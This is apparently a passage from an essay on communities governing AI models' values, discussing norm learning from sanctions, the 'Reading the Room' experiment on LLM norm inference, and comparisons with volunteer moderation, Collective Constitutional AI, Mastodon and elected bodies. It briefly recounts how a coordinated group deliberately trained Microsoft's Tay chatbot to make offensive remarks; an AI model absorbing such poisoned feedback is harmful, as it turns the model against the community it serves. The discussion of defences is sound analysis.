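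A committee has to anticipate problems and put its standards into words. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also learn from its users. The researchers observe that societies hold together although their members disagree about values, partly because people share a sense of what is appropriate, which differs between a comedy club and a kindergarten. They define a norm as a pattern of behaviour that a group's customary approval and disapproval encourages. Both count as "sanctions", so a laugh or a frown can teach a newcomer as much as a written rule.

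A community can add its explicit norms to an AI system's instructions, but no single sentence captures implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that developers provide a general model with basic legal and safety limits, and that communities adapt the model to their own standards. It would learn from members' praise and criticism, both of the model and of each other. Records of past bans could also help.

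Within the community, such a bot would be a public good: every member can use it, and one member's use leaves no less for anyone else. Public goods tend to suffer from free riding. Suppose a forum has 500 members, and correcting the bot takes one of them a minute but saves every member a second. The group saves 500 seconds for 60 seconds of work, but the member who does the work saves only one. If all the members consider only their own time, nobody corrects the bot. Leibo and colleagues think the problem may be less severe, because people who take the trouble to uphold a group's norms can earn its trust.

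The record of moderation suggests that a few people would do most of the correcting, as a few do most of the editing on Wikipedia. The bot would then learn the standards of its most active members, which may differ from the community's. Factions could also train it deliberately, as a coordinated group did in 2016 when it taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to make offensive remarks. Leibo and colleagues propose that a bot should judge which users are trustworthy before learning from them, and should test new norms before acting on them. These precautions are sensible, but somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and on Croatian Wikipedia the clique's friends held the job of detecting false accounts.

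### Whether an LLM can learn a group's norms

The proposal also depends on an LLM's ability to work out what a group is objecting to. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small artificial community. Two LLM agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions and shared their reasoning. They followed an arbitrary norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", that a third agent, the newcomer, had not been told. If the newcomer broke the norm, the others replied only "No response", so it could not use their reasoning.

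The researchers invented or adapted 48 such norms so that the newcomer could not already know them from its training. A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten debates largely failed to learn them. It answered the questions correctly less than 30% of the time, well below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally.

Wynn and colleagues then added a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's replies to match it. They tried several versions, including one that rewrote replies to resemble those of the established agents and another that compared replies the group had accepted with replies it had ignored. These components helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of norm and the model.

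The researchers next gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. If the norm was to include a smiley face, one agent might also write entirely in lower case. The newcomer copied the habits along with the norm, and the versions of the newcomer that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. When the researchers capped replies at 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomer generally did not become more selective. With the model that had worked best until then, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier studies found that they copy less when doing so has a downside.

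This is a serious problem for a bot that learns from reactions. In the cycling forum, it might treat a popular member's catchphrase as compulsory and miss the rule that members actually enforce. However, the experiment was deliberately hard. It is difficult to tell from silence what went wrong, whereas forum members often explain what annoyed them, and real norms usually have a purpose that an LLM may recognise. The newcomer was also a small model, although the added components could use stronger ones.

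The result matters less to a committee that writes its rules down, as users of Rules Hub and Botender do. But communities also have unwritten norms, such as r/AskReddit's removal of comments that only say thanks. *VASTU* (2026) likewise reports that language models struggle to recognise the values of online communities. For now, members probably cannot rely on an AI system to pick up their standards without instructions, so whoever writes those instructions will keep a good deal of power.

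### Other trials of community control

Volunteer moderation is the best large record of small groups making and enforcing rules over many years under a company that can overrule them. Other existing trials are closer to control over AI values in who takes part, what they decide and how easily they can leave.

| | Volunteer moderation | Collective Constitutional AI | Mastodon servers | Elected local bodies |
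|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people decide** | Conduct and content | An AI model's principles | Conduct and content | Local rules and services |
| **How long they govern** | Often years | One exercise | Often years | Fixed terms |
| **How members join** | By choice | As part of a representative sample | By choice | By living there |
| **How rule-makers lose power** | Rarely by members' vote | They hold no office | Usually by the server owner's decision | Elections |
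| **Who can overrule them** | The platform | The AI company | No central company | Higher authorities and courts |

Collective Constitutional AI is closer to control over AI values in what people decide. CIP and the AI company Anthropic asked a representative sample of Americans to agree on principles, then fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's model Claude to follow them. The participants shaped an LLM's values directly, and they had not selected themselves by joining a forum. But they did not have to apply the principles to one another, hear appeals or deal with a colleague who abused the position. The exercise shows that members of the public can write principles for a model, but not what happens to a group that holds this power for ten years.

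Such exercises seldom continue. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, say that large public dialogues are too often "one-off experiments" because they need skilled staff, money and lasting political support. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that attempts to democratise control of AI values do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted, and that AI companies lack strong incentives to give up control. Some of their employees are more favourable to sharing it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want communities to be able to customise AI systems under "many legitimate centers of oversight" (*Positive Alignment*). Volunteer communities have at least shown they can keep going without a grant or a new funding decision.

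Wikipedia's history includes more direct evidence about community control over AI than any ban or block. *ORES* (2019) describes a system through which volunteers on several language editions helped to build and audit machine-learning programs, including ones that rate the quality of edits. Editors supplied training examples and organised their own checks for mistakes, so the community affected by the AI system had continuing control over it. However, the programs only scored contributions and did not answer readers' questions.

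Mastodon is the better comparison for a community that runs an AI model on its own computers. The people who run a Mastodon server can change its rules or keep it open without a company's permission. Other servers can block one they find intolerable, which limits the harm to outsiders without anyone taking it over. Members may still have no more say than on Discord, since whoever runs the server controls it. Schneider argues that spreading control across many servers is not enough, and that the underlying technology should also support shared government within them.

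For control over an AI assistant's values in a school or town, elected local bodies are a closer comparison than any website. Their members and constituents did not come together because they agreed, and moving away is expensive. Voters can remove councillors or school board members, and courts can sometimes protect a minority from them. School authorities already choose textbooks and library books for a captive audience. However, an assistant is harder for parents to check than a textbook, because its text isn't fixed and they would need to know which questions to ask.
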